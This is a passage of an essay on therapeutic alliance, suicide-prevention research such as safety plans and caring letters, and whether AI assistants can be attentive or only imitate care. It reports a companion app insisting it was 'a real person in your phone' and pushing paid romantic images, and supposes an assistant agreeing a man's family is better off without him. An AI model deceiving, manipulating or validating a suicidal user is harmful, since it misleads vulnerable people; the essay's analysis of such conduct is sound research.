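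Feeling understood is also different from hearing one's words repeated. Trainee therapists learn to make empathic reflections, sentences that restate what the client seems to mean, such as "it sounds as if you're worn out". In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) pooled 43 samples and found virtually no relation between the use of these sentences and how well the session or the treatment went. The studies recorded whether therapists made reflections but not how well they made them, and the researchers think timing and adjustment explain the result. They describe one therapist who guessed wrongly that a client was criticizing herself and continued despite signs that she disagreed. In a successful exchange, the client corrects the guess and the therapist uses the correction. This is close to what Tronto calls responsiveness, which can't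 be measured by counting sympathetic sentences.

The bad guess caused a small rupture, the clinical word for a strain or break in the alliance. Some clients complain openly, while others go quiet, change the subject or agree too readily, which a therapist can easily mistake for progress. Ruptures are common and can start without a loss of warmth. *Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures*, a study of 221 client records from a training clinic, found that disagreement over goals or tasks was more likely to lead to a rupture than a weakening bond was.

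To repair a rupture in the alliance, a therapist might admit the misunderstanding, explain why she suggested a task, or change the task. Eubanks, Muran and Safran (2018), in *Alliance Rupture Repair*, pooled 11 studies with 1,314 clients and found a correlation of .29 between repair and good outcomes. But they found no reliable benefit for clients in six studies of training or supervising therapists in repair. The training may have been poor, or repair may be easier with clients who were going to do well anyway.

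### When the client is suicidal

Most of this research measures symptoms in people with depression, anxiety and similar conditions. Far fewer studies have examined whether the alliance protects people from suicide. Dunster-Page and colleagues (2017) reviewed 12 studies of how the alliance relates to suicidal thoughts, self-harm or attempts, and found some evidence that a stronger alliance was associated with fewer suicidal thoughts and less self-harm. Huggett and colleagues (2022) reviewed only studies of psychotherapy and found mixed results across studies that differed widely in their patients and measures.

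Two trials listed by Flückiger and colleagues show how widely results vary. Among 57 people in Switzerland who had attempted suicide, the correlation between early alliance and a combined measure of depression and suicidality was .56, twice the general average. Among 101 people with borderline personality disorder, it was .08 for a combined measure of suicidality, depression and how kindly they treated themselves. The gap is probably too wide to be due to chance, but the patients, treatments and questionnaires all differed. Suicide is too rare for studies of this size to detect an effect on deaths.

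Suicidal people plausibly speak more openly to someone they trust, and the reviews are consistent with that, but they don't show that building an alliance prevents suicide. The better evidence on suicidal behaviour comes from trials of brief, structured help, some of which involves hardly any conversation.

### Safety plans

A safety plan is a short written list that a clinician and a suicidal person make together, usually in under an hour. It has fixed headings in a fixed order. The person writes down the signs that a crisis is coming, what she can do alone to get through it, where she can go and whom she can see for distraction, whom she can ask for help, which professionals or crisis services to contact, and how to make her surroundings safer.

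Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) studied this method in nine emergency departments for US military veterans. Five offered a safety plan and at least two follow-up phone calls, in which staff asked about risk, went back over the plan and encouraged the patient to start treatment. Four gave their usual care. Over the next six months, 36 of 1,186 patients (3.0%) in the first group showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 24 of 454 (5.3%) in the second. The first group was also more likely to attend outpatient treatment. The researchers compared hospitals and did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls. Nuij and colleagues (2021) pooled six studies of similar interventions and found 43% less suicidal behaviour, but no effect on suicidal thoughts.

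That combination makes sense if a plan helps people get through a crisis without removing its causes. Such a plan also fits Bordin's account of alliances with very frightened people. Its goal is narrow, its tasks are concrete, and each person gives their own answers under the standard headings. A clinician can still fill in the form mechanically, and a patient probably won't use a plan that involves ringing a sister she is desperate not to burden.

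### Letters after discharge

Caring contacts are brief messages that a service sends after someone leaves hospital or an emergency department. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto and the statistician Alan Bostrom ran the best-known trial, which began in San Francisco around 1970 with 3,005 people hospitalized because they were depressed or suicidal. A month after discharge, 843 had refused further treatment or dropped out of it. Motto and Bostrom randomly assigned these 843 to receive letters or no contact.

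The letters came monthly at first, then less often, for five years. Each was a few lines long and came from the member of the research team who had interviewed the person in hospital. A typical letter said that it had been some time since the person was at the hospital, that the staff hoped things were going well, and that they would be glad to hear back. It contained no advice or requests. The staff varied the wording from one letter to the next and answered anyone who wrote back.

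Motto and Bostrom reported in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (2001) that 7 of the 389 people who got letters died by suicide in the first two years (1.8%), compared with 16 of the 454 who did not (3.5%). After five years the totals were 15 and 21, and the difference kept shrinking until it disappeared. A few more or fewer deaths would have changed the early result, but few interventions have been found to lower suicide rates, and these people had turned down all the other help they were offered.

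Later trials used postcards, phone calls and text messages, with less consistent results. Milner and colleagues (2015) pooled 12 studies of brief contact and found no statistically significant reduction in suicide or in the proportion of people who harmed themselves again. In the three studies that counted episodes of self-harm, people who were contacted had about a third fewer on average. Milner and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not yet justify wide use. Skopp and colleagues (2023) reviewed randomized trials of caring contacts and found fewer suicide attempts in the first year, but the figures for deaths were compatible with either benefit or harm. The letters probably help some people for a while, but it is uncertain whether they save lives.

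The alliance correlation of .56 came from a treatment in Bern that combined all these elements. A person who had recently attempted suicide described the attempt in her own words on video, then watched the recording with her therapist. Together they wrote down her warning signs and how she would respond to them. Over the next two years she received letters, partly standard in wording and signed by the therapist. Gysin-Maillart and colleagues (2016) tested the treatment with 120 patients and counted 5 further attempts in the treated group and 41 in the group that had only an assessment. Arvilommi and colleagues (2022) compared the same programme with ordinary crisis counselling in Finland and found no significant difference, so competent counselling may be just as effective.

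These trials count against Noddings's suspicion of care that follows rules, because they show that a scripted message can come from people who are paying attention. Motto's staff sent nearly the same few lines to hundreds of people on a fixed schedule. By Noddings's test, the letters should look like an attempt to take credit for caring. But someone had noticed that people who leave hospital and refuse treatment tend to drop out of sight, and the letters answered that need. Tronto's account fits this case better because, on her view, the attentiveness lies in the whole arrangement, including the decision to write to people who had stopped coming and the reply to anyone who answered.

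The trials support the scripted referral much less. Motto's letters reached people weeks or months after a crisis, came from someone they had met, and made no demands. A scripted referral arrives while the person is still explaining what is wrong, and it sends her to a stranger. Unlike the letters, it also doesn't come from someone who would read her reply and write back.

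## The view that an assistant can only imitate attentiveness

The people who received Motto's letters could believe that somebody at the hospital had thought of them. Many philosophers and psychologists hold that nobody could be right to believe this of an assistant, however good its replies. They argue that attending to a person in distress means being moved by her, and that nothing in a language model can be moved. They conclude that its attentive words are imitation, which either wrongs her by misleading her or fails to give her what she most wanted.

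This worry is common. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of 101 articles, found that 29 of them raised concerns about a lack of empathy or human presence. But critics disagree about what exactly a model lacks, and some of their accounts are more convincing than others.

### What an assistant lacks

The best-known version of this view concerns feeling. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, conclude that empathic AI in medicine is "impossible, immoral, or both". They distinguish recognizing an emotion from resonating with it and from wanting to help. They expect AI to become good at recognition but think a clinician also needs resonance. As a patient talks, the clinician's feelings shift with the patient's and guide the clinician in imagining what this illness is like for that patient. A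 program, in their view, can only apply rules about cases. They compare a system that recognizes emotions without sharing them to a psychopath, who reads people well but feels no remorse.

Montemayor and colleagues also consider "empathy*", a fallback that gets the same results as empathy without the resonance. They reject it because helping someone takes attention directed by an intention to help, which they say AI lacks, so it could only "care" by accident. That last step is weak, because developers train a model to respond helpfully, and if it does so nearly every time, luck is a poor explanation. A fairer objection would be that the model doesn't do it for the patient's sake.

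Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, puts more weight on the time and effort empathy takes. She first made the case in a short comment, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, develops it. People have limited time and emotional energy, and they often avoid empathizing when they can. Someone who empathizes anyway shows the other person that they matter. A model's reply takes essentially no effort, and anyone else would get one just as warm. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that empathy changes what people expect of each other later. A friend who sits up with someone tonight gives them reason to think he will still be around next month.

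*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) disputes Perry's view that attention is valuable because it involves choosing one person over others. It cites an experiment in which people who came to see empathy as unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another social group. Someone hugged for this reason probably wouldn't value the hug less on learning about the change in belief behind it. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI tuned to one person, which would treat that person as more important than anyone else. But the AI would never have chosen that person over anyone, so its attention would still lack what Perry thinks makes attention valuable.

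Attention that takes effort to give can also be hard to accept. The sister's nightly calls are strong evidence of love by Perry's standard, but the bereaved woman can't bear them. She may have written to an assistant at ten past four because doing so wouldn't tire anyone.

In *Processed Empathy*, O'Driscoll and Dechant (2026) trace care to mortality. Living things constantly work to stay alive, and O'Driscoll and Dechant think people resonate with one another because they share that fragility. On their view, an AI can't care because it can't die. They borrow Bekkers and Ciaunica's comparison to a computer that can calculate the pressure and humidity of a rainstorm but never gets wet. They call AI companions "social zombies" and an AI's claim to have feelings "ontological gaslighting".

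The rainstorm comparison assumes, without showing it, that care is like rain, which a computer can simulate without getting anything wet. Care may instead be like addition, since a computer simulating addition really adds. Mortality is clearly not enough for care, because bacteria struggle to stay alive and don't care about anyone. It may not be necessary either, and O'Driscoll and Dechant don't explain why a being that can't die couldn't love those who can.

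Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026), in *Missing the human in AI*, object that the relationship between a user and a chatbot isn't reciprocal. All three used Replika, a companion app, for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept journals. Their chatbots proposed doing yoga together and sharing cookies, and one insisted that it was "a real person in your phone". Monti and colleagues argue that care arises between beings who can all be hurt and come to depend on others. In their view, an app harms a user's dignity when it invites her to confide her needs to something that has none, because she is sincere and receives only a simulation in return.

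A helpline caller doesn't expect to look after the volunteer in return, so reciprocity can't mean that each party helps the other. Monti and colleagues have a better point if they mean that the volunteer could one day be the caller. Some of what disturbed them, though, came from how the company sells Replika. One of them asked the app for a friendly selfie and got a blurred romantic one with a prompt to pay for an upgrade. An assistant could lack reciprocity without using romantic images to sell upgrades.

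Gauntlett-Gilbert states the view most plainly in *Caution With Chatbots?*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. He accepts that accurate, personal and gently worded information in the middle of the night may be a great benefit. "But it isn't care," he writes, because the chatbot has no more empathy than a fruit fly. In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, the philosopher Grace Helton (2026) grants assistants slightly more. Helton says a language model can arguably give a person care, since its reassuring words do her good, but can't care about her. Helton uses "caring about" someone to mean wanting her good for her own sake, which is closer to Noddings's motivational displacement than to the phase Tronto calls "caring about".

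### Eighteen chaplains build chatbots

Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, put the question to 18 university chaplains in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, who had between a few months and 23 years of experience in the job. These chaplains see students of any faith or none, often about grief, loneliness or exam stress, and they don't diagnose anyone.

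Each session lasted about an hour, and nearly all were held by video. After an interview, the chaplain built four chatbots with a tool for customizing ChatGPT. One was for any student the chaplain might meet. The others were for three fictional students: Maya, whose sense of identity has shifted; Leo, who is grieving; and Samira, who wants support in her faith. The chaplain tried out each chatbot by typing what a student might write, then answered more questions. Wester and colleagues sorted 82 passages from the recordings into four themes: Listening, Connecting, Carrying and Wanting.

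When discussing listening, the chaplains said they talk little at first and pay attention to what a student avoids saying. One thought he could help someone heal simply by being present in silence. The chatbots answered every message immediately, and a chaplain who disliked the pace said her own practice involved far more listening.

Connecting covered what people in a room communicate through their faces, tone of voice and the arrangement of chairs. One chaplain wears a pride ribbon so that students know they are safe with her. Another thought her chatbot gave good advice but felt no connection with it, and said there was something healing in sitting next to another person.

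Carrying meant taking on part of a student's trouble and taking responsibility for what one says about it. One chaplain thought his chatbot's advice on finding meaning in life was correct, but that a student would be disappointed to hear it from him because it could have come from a self-help book. A chaplain who has struggled with the same question can offer "a meeting between two lives". Others said that an AI doesn't know what suffering is like, and that it takes no responsibility for its advice because it doesn't care about people.

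The last theme, Wanting, is the most surprising, since critics usually complain that a chatbot wants nothing. The chaplains try not to want anything from a student, and they found the chatbots too eager, always asking for more information and giving far too much back. "*I recently lost my mother* and then you get 300 words back," one said. Another felt that ChatGPT wanted to be liked, though she added that she couldn't really use that word. The individualized reply to the bereaved woman is less than half as long as that 300-word reply, but it also asks her for a lot, and some of these chaplains would probably have cut it to two sentences.

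Only some of the chaplains' complaints support the view that assistants can only imitate attentiveness. A developer could fix much of what bothered them under Wanting, and some of it under Listening, by making the assistant give shorter replies and ask fewer questions. The complaints about faces and rooms apply to any written message, including Motto's letters. Only Carrying depends on what the speaker is, so if the chaplains are right about it, better wording won't help.

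The study is stronger evidence of what skilled listeners value than of what assistants can do. The chaplains had little experience with ChatGPT, spent about five minutes on each chatbot, and had voiced many of their doubts before they built anything. A few were more hopeful. One sometimes forgot she was writing to a machine and thought that might be useful. No students took part, but one chaplain said some students who came to her had already talked to Snapchat's AI. It seemed to have helped a little, and they still wanted to see a person.

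### Carers who feel nothing

A nurse at the end of a double shift may say the right thing to a frightened patient while feeling only tired, and a helpline volunteer on the ninth call of the night may be relying on her training. If attentiveness requires being emotionally moved, they are imitating it too. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the plan for a research review, makes a similar point about definitions. Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. People who say AI can't be empathic because it can't feel are therefore applying a stricter standard than clinicians usually face.

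Noddings would accept part of this conclusion, since she didn't count the school staff's polite sympathy as care. Other critics can argue that it doesn't apply to the nurse. Montemayor and colleagues point out that although people can't decide to resonate with another person, they can decide to attend to her and try to imagine what she is going through, and the feeling often follows. On Perry's account, the tired nurse does better than a rested one because attending to the patient demands more of her. O'Driscoll and Dechant, like Monti and colleagues, could say that the nurse may herself be ill and frightened one day, whatever she feels tonight.

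Kreitmair (2025) argues in *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* that patients need recognition, which means being treated as a person whose reasons count, and that this doesn't require shared feeling. A professor can recognize a heartbroken student by extending a deadline without feeling any heartbreak. In Kreitmair's account, recognition has to be voluntary, conscious and mutual. A nurse's attention qualifies because she could brush the patient off and chooses not to. Kreitmair thinks a chatbot can't accept anyone because it is unable to disapprove of them.

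These replies let the nurse count as attentive by changing the first step of the argument. An attentive person no longer has to be moved, as long as she could be moved or could have refused. This requirement is easier to believe, but it makes it harder to say what a patient would lose if the same words came from a machine, since the nurse's feelings play no part in tonight's care anyway. Perhaps the difference shows when the situation changes. If the patient starts to cry, the nurse may discover that she does care, and stay past the end of her shift.

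Kreitmair also says that a chatbot's kind words are not freely given, because its makers built it to be pleasant. But helpline volunteers are also taught what to say, and they say it on scheduled shifts, so training can't be what separates them from a model. The volunteer differs because she can understand and mean the words she was taught, and Kreitmair would say that this takes consciousness.

*AI is beating doctors at empathy*, an article from the University of Leicester, argues that tired carers are a poor benchmark in any case. It attributes the finding that AI seems more empathic than doctors to health systems that overload doctors, and it recommends longer consultations and less paperwork. Kreitmair likewise denies that a shortage of staff makes an inadequate encounter acceptable. Both may be right about how to run a hospital, but the bereaved woman would be alone without the assistant.

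### Whether a model has anything that can be moved

Most people who make the imitation argument assume that AI systems have no experiences, though the question is unsettled. Kreitmair calls the opposite view implausible, at least for current chatbots. Helton presumes that language models have no feelings or interests of their own. When a commenter asked what justified this, since a model with desires would seem to have interests, she answered that desires probably require experiences such as pleasure and pain. She added that the human visual system also learns in complex ways, but nobody thinks it has desires.

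Her example shows that complex learning doesn't prove desire, but it leaves open whether language models have any desires. A model's own statements are weak evidence, because it learned to write from people who had feelings and would probably produce sentences about feelings whether or not it had them.

The versions of the argument depend on this question to different degrees. The one about felt emotion depends on it most, but Montemayor and colleagues are inconsistent about whether empathy requires feeling. They describe resonance as something a person experiences, yet in answering an objection they say that the person who empathizes "needs no qualitative states", meaning that she need not experience anything at that moment. Their case rests on AI having no experiences if resonance is essential, and otherwise on their claims about motives and attention. Researchers could partly investigate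 those claims by studying how models work.

Perry's version of this view would mostly hold even if a model were found to have feelings. Such a model could still attend to millions of people at once, so each of them could learn little from its attention about how much she mattered. O'Driscoll and Dechant would presumably still object that the model couldn't die.

### Separating what care is from what does harm

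Even if the first three steps are sound and an assistant's attentive words are imitation, it doesn't follow that they hurt anyone. No clinical trial could decide whether a reply counts as care, because that depends on what care is. Whether such replies leave people worse off is a separate question of fact. Helton distinguishes these questions. She argues that relationships in which a model mimics a friend are bad in themselves, but she thinks the case against AI companions will rest mainly on their effects.

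Montemayor and colleagues offer evidence from studies of doctors about how attentiveness affects patients. Patients tell more of their history to a doctor who seems attuned to them. They are more likely to follow treatment if they think the doctor is genuinely worried, and they cope better with a cancer diagnosis if they felt accompanied when they heard it. In each case, the benefit is associated with what the patient perceives. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) describes a stricter view, that a patient must sense real feelings in the carer before the medical benefits follow, but this too concerns the patient's perception. Studies of human doctors can't show what happens when a program gives the same impression, or when the patient knows that it is a program.

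Other predictions of harm have less support. O'Driscoll and Dechant expect people who rely on AI companions to withdraw from others and lose the habit of empathy. But they also cite early research in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as human contact in the short term, and say the long-term effects on society are unknown. Ajeesh and Joseph (2025), in *The compassion illusion*, fear that people who get used to endlessly patient machines will find their friends inadequate. This is plausible, but they argue for it more than they test it. *In praise of empathic AI* suggests instead that more people could flourish if AI helped them feel heard, whether or not the AI is empathic.

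Rubin and colleagues come closest to discussing people in crisis. They cite research showing that people call crisis lines mainly to have someone to talk to, and they worry that repeat callers would get worse if only a bot answered. They also say that most of their proposal is theoretical.

There is better evidence that many people would feel they were missing something. In an experiment by Perry, reported in the science magazine Nautilus, people could get an immediate reply from a chatbot about an emotional experience or wait for a human one. Forty percent were willing to wait, for as long as two years. They said they wanted someone who could truly understand and care for them. The other 60% preferred the chatbot. So imitation may lack something that matters to some people and not to others, though a preference doesn't show which reply would have helped more. A person in crisis also can't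 wait that long, or even overnight, for a reply.

### Whether saying "I'm an AI" removes the deception

People can be wronged without being worse off, as when a friend tells them a comforting lie. In *Empathy-Simulating Chatbots*, Fernandes describes two ways a chatbot might deceive users. Some may think they are writing to a person. Others know it is a chatbot but believe it understands them and feels for them.

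A plain statement that the assistant is an AI deals with the first mistake, which the bereaved woman hasn't made, since she apologizes for "telling a computer this". People can still make the second mistake after reading that statement. The individualized reply says "I'm an AI", but a few lines later it says "I'd like to hear about her", which sounds like a wish. The scripted referral has the same problem, because it opens with "I'm sorry" although nobody has read her message. Most people probably treat that as a formula, like a recorded apology for a delayed train, but a reply fitted to her own words is much easier to take as sincere.

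Some users respond emotionally without holding any false belief. Monti and colleagues knew how language models work, but one of them began to feel sorry for her Replika and bought it some jeans. She also stayed on the app for half an hour after her partner had called her to dinner, though she wasn't enjoying it. Her response is like an optical illusion that persists after someone has measured the lines, so "deception" is the wrong word for it.

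Montemayor and colleagues also speak of manipulation, because simulated empathy triggers social responses that evolved for dealing with other living creatures. That charge fits better, but whether the manipulation wrongs anyone depends partly on its purpose. A company that uses warm wording to lengthen sessions is exploiting its users. It is much less clear that warm wording exploits a frightened person if it keeps her reading until she feels able to call a crisis line.

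Gauntlett-Gilbert thinks valid consent takes more than a label, and that companies should tell every user of a "caring" chatbot that the interaction will never contain true care or empathy, even if the user comes to feel that it does. He considers two comparisons that might suggest this warning is unnecessary. People enjoy fiction while knowing it is invented, and doctors sometimes give patients a sugar pill and tell them what it is. He replies that nobody thinks a novel understands them, because novels don't answer personal questions. This answers the comparison with fiction but not the one with the sugar pill. A patient who knows the pill is sugar may still feel better, and a well-informed user is in roughly the same position.

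His warning could also harm someone who already believes that nobody cares about her, because she might take it as confirmation. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) reports that people find a reply less supportive when they believe AI helped to write it, so even a milder disclosure may make a reply less comforting. And if it is unsettled whether AI systems have experiences, nobody knows enough to say flatly that they feel nothing.

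An assistant can avoid most of the deception by making fewer claims about itself. Ajeesh and Joseph ask designers not to imply that a system is conscious, which would rule out an assistant telling a user that it shares her pain. Statements about her situation don't have this problem, because a sentence like "Five weeks is so little time" is true whether a friend or a program writes it.

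## The view that attentiveness lies in what is noticed and done

On the conduct view, an assistant is attentive when it notices what a person needs and responds well, whatever goes on inside it. If a true and fitting sentence is worth the same whoever writes it, an attentive reply may not require feeling. Tronto's account is a natural starting point for this view because she treats care as something people do.

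### Care without an inner state

Meacham and Studley (2017), in *Could a Robot Care?*, argue that a care robot's expressive movements can help create a caring environment even if the robot has no feelings or intentions. They first made this argument in an earlier paper, *Care is in the Air*. By their definition, a caring environment requires behaviour that shows attention to signs of vulnerability and responds appropriately, and it must give people good reason to expect that this will continue.

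The first argument for this view is that nobody has direct access to anyone else's feelings, yet people have caring relationships with one another and with some animals, so there is no reason to demand more of a machine. The argument is weak because a patient who can't see a nurse's concern can still infer it from what she does, and may feel cheated if it turns out she had none.

Meacham and Studley's second argument is better. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty described facing a man who is furious with him. He could not separate the man's anger from the shouting and gestures, and he located it in the space between them. Meacham and Studley think care exists between people in the same way. On this view, a patient who experiences a caring exchange with a robot is not deceived, because the exchange is real.

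An actor can shout and wave his arms without being angry, but he stops when the curtain falls. His conduct before and after the performance distinguishes it from real anger. Conduct over a longer period also distinguishes real care from a pretense of it. A con man may listen well to a widow for months before he asks her to sign over her house. The view that attentiveness lies in conduct therefore has to judge a carer on a long and varied record, in which a single good reply counts for little.

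Meacham and Studley also cite evidence that people may not respond to machines as they do to one another. In brain-imaging studies from 2010 and 2012, people reacted less strongly to a robot's displays of emotion than to a human's, and interacting with artificial partners did not activate brain regions that may help people infer what others are thinking. Those studies predate today's assistants, and people's reactions may change as they get used to such machines.

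### Feeling attended to

Psychologists who study close relationships use the term perceived responsiveness for a person's sense that someone else understands, validates and cares for her. Only she can report it. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, cite research by De Freitas and colleagues on companion-style conversations, which found that users benefited from feeling attended to, whether the companion was a human or an AI. This seems to support the conduct view, but Ghosh and colleagues find it alarming, because chatbots are good at producing that feeling and, they argue, cannot replace human connection.

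Perceived responsiveness can't be the whole standard for attentiveness. Feeling cared for partly involves believing that the other party wants what is good for you, and if the critics of assistants are right, a user who believes this of an assistant is mistaken. Feeling understood can also be misleading. A man who says his family would be better off without him may feel deeply understood by an assistant that agrees. The conduct view therefore needs a standard for the reply itself as well as for how he received it.

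### What to look for in a conversation

A man asks an assistant to help him write an advert to rehome his dog, and adds that he won't be around to look after her much longer. An attentive assistant would notice this indirect sign of possible distress rather than just write a charming advert. It would also ask what he means before assuming anything, because he might be thinking about suicide, but he might also be terminally ill or about to emigrate.

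He answers that he is moving into a care home that doesn't take pets. The assistant should still help with the advert, but it should also respond to the loss of his home and his dog, perhaps by suggesting that he look for an owner who would bring her to visit. It should be truthful about its limits, so it shouldn't say that it knows how he feels or will always be there for him. If he then says he is glad to be moving and only losing the dog upsets him, it should stop consoling him about the house.

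Anyone with a full record of the conversation could check these five things without deciding whether the assistant has experiences. Reviewers might still disagree, as the clinicians who scored replies for OpenAI did about a quarter of the time. The standard isn't easy for people to meet either. The school staff in Noddings's story would fail it, because they assumed they knew what kind of parents these were and didn't reconsider when the parents objected.

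Responding to someone's situation includes considering the people around them. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 young adults in the US with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression to design AI support for situations such as telling someone close to them that they were struggling. One participant described giving an AI details of how the other person usually reacts, so that it could suggest what to say and how to leave the conversation if necessary. Liu and Ishfaq conclude that an assistant should fit its help to the user's existing relationships. The study is small, and it shows what people want from AI, not what works. But by its standard, a good conversation with the bereaved woman would eventually discuss her sister, and the assistant might help the woman tell her that a short text would be enough on some nights.

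An assistant needs more than a disclaimer to be truthful about its limits. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci (2026) set up two custom assistants on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, instructing one to be warm and the other neutral. Both received the same message from a user who hadn't slept in days, kept thinking everyone would be better off without them, and didn't want to call anyone. The user asked the assistant to stay and tell them what to do. Both assistants directed the user to emergency and crisis services and offered to help write a message to someone the user trusted. The warm assistant also wrote, "I can stay with you in this conversation".

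Branch and Covaci think this sentence may help someone to keep seeking help, but they also see it as a promise of company that the system can't keep once the session ends. They suggest a brief acknowledgement followed by prominent steps towards human help. They did not test the replies on users. Neither reply, as printed, asks the person anything, so both would fail to ask before assuming, whatever their tone.

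### Attention in a transformer

The word "attention" has a technical meaning in AI that is easy to confuse with the moral one. Today's assistants mostly run on transformers, a type of neural network built around an operation that engineers named attention. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. With these lists stacked into tables Q, K and V, and with d<sub>k</sub> as the length of each key, the operation is:

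$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For each token, the model scores how relevant the other available tokens are, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the tokens' values.

A language model computes attention weights between the words of a shopping list exactly as it does for a message about a dead mother. A large weight between "mum" and "died" helps it predict what comes next, but it isn't concern for the person who wrote those words. A model can also weight a sentence about being a burden heavily and still answer it badly.

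*Morality in AI* (Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak, 2025) accepts that transformer attention is only matrix multiplication and involves no consciousness, but proposes connecting it to Murdoch's loving attention because both select what matters from a larger amount of information. The paper starts from her example of a mother-in-law who comes to see her daughter-in-law as "refreshingly simple" rather than "vulgar". A language model represents words as points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where words with related meanings tend to lie close together. Researchers have found that some directions in this space correspond to moral qualities such as fairness.

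Bombaerts and colleagues suggest that developers could use this structure to make models favour considerate interpretations that account for more of the context. Developers might change what they train the model to do, adjust its weights while it runs, or redesign the attention operation itself. In a master's thesis, Delisse experimented with shifting a model's word associations. All three describe their proposal as exploratory.

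The proposal risks copying the result of Murdoch's attention without the looking that produced it. The mother-in-law's new words matter because she looked again and saw her daughter-in-law more justly. A model with a built-in preference for kind words would call any daughter-in-law refreshingly simple, even one who was vulgar. This could harm someone in distress. A woman who says she is a burden may need someone to ask what she means, but a model that leans towards generous interpretations might just assure her that her family loves her. Training a model to reconsider its first reading would be closer to Murdoch's idea.

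### What a model represents about a user's distress

On the conduct view, an assistant doesn't need any particular inner state to be attentive. Its internal processes may still help predict whether it will respond well in untested situations.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, such as sadness or fear, they had the model write short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the resulting pattern an emotion vector.

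They then gave the model messages that implied an emotion without naming it. In one, a user's dog of fourteen years had died that morning, and the user didn't know what to do with the dog's things. The "sad" vector became more active just before the model began its reply. A message about a break-in had the same effect on the "afraid" vector. All twelve messages, including happy ones, activated the "loving" vector, which they take as consistent with a tendency to reply with empathy. In other experiments, they found that changing the vectors directly altered the model's preferences and behaviour.

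These results suggest that the model represents a user's distress even when the user doesn't name it. But the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, rather than keeping a lasting record of how any one person feels. The model can still follow a person's state through a conversation by using transformer attention to draw on its earlier representations.

Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings don't imply that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) replies that emotion in living things reorganizes attention, motivation and speed of decision, whereas the vectors affect the model's output without doing this. If that is right, the study found nothing like Noddings's motivational displacement, in which the carer's motives turn towards the other person's need. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026)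 also warns against treating such internal evidence as proof of human-like emotional understanding. Someone who thinks conduct is enough for attentiveness can accept both points.

These representations may miss indirect signs, which matters more for the conduct view. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect posts about self-harm from the internal activity of four small models. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting, the best classifier for each model scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on one set of social media posts, but only between 0.70 and 0.82 on another, which contained more figurative language. Many of the posts the classifiers missed used metaphor, and many of the false alarms were posts by mental health campaigners. Larger models may do better. Even an accurate classifier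 would show only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it when it replies.

Recognizing danger and responding well to it are separate abilities. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another AI model checked each reply against a list of 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. When the researchers told the models what kind of disclosure a post contained, the models generally refused less often, but their replies did not reliably become safer. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, the share of faulty replies rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 39% to 57%. The researchers also suppressed the tendency to refuse inside two of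 the models, which made them engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer.

Instructions written with clinicians worked much better. They covered how to acknowledge what the person had said, check on immediate safety and help the person find support. These instructions significantly reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons between models and datasets. The study covered single replies and relied on an AI judge, so it doesn't show that anyone would have been helped. But it suggests that the people who write a model's instructions can supply much of what attentiveness requires on the conduct view.

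### Who answers for an assistant

Even an assistant that responds perfectly has nothing at stake. Ghosh and colleagues write that a chatbot offers "responsiveness without obligation and empathy without consequence". They hold that care involves responsibility, reciprocity and the possibility of repair. If a chatbot gives harmful advice, responsibility is hard to assign and tends to fall on the user, who may already be in trouble. The assistant can't find out whether its care helped once the user closes the window. DeFalco, in *Towards a Theory of Posthuman Care*, questions the assumption that good care must be human, but still treats obligation as essential.

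Meacham and Studley think a robot can meet Tronto's requirements of attentiveness, competence and responsiveness, but they find responsibility harder to account for. Someone responsible can normally be sanctioned, and sanctions seem to require a target that cares about its own continued existence. They consider counting responsible-looking behaviour as responsibility, but doubt that this is what most people mean by the word. They also suggest dropping the requirement, because predictable behaviour serves the same ethical purpose. Predictability is not an adequate substitute, because predictable behaviour can still be unhelpful and gives a person nobody to turn to when something goes wrong.

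A better reply is that the responsibility belongs to the developer. The staff who sent Motto's letters, not the letters themselves, were responsible for the people who received them. In Tronto's account, different people can take on different parts of care, so a program could do some of the noticing and responding while its developer is responsible for the whole.

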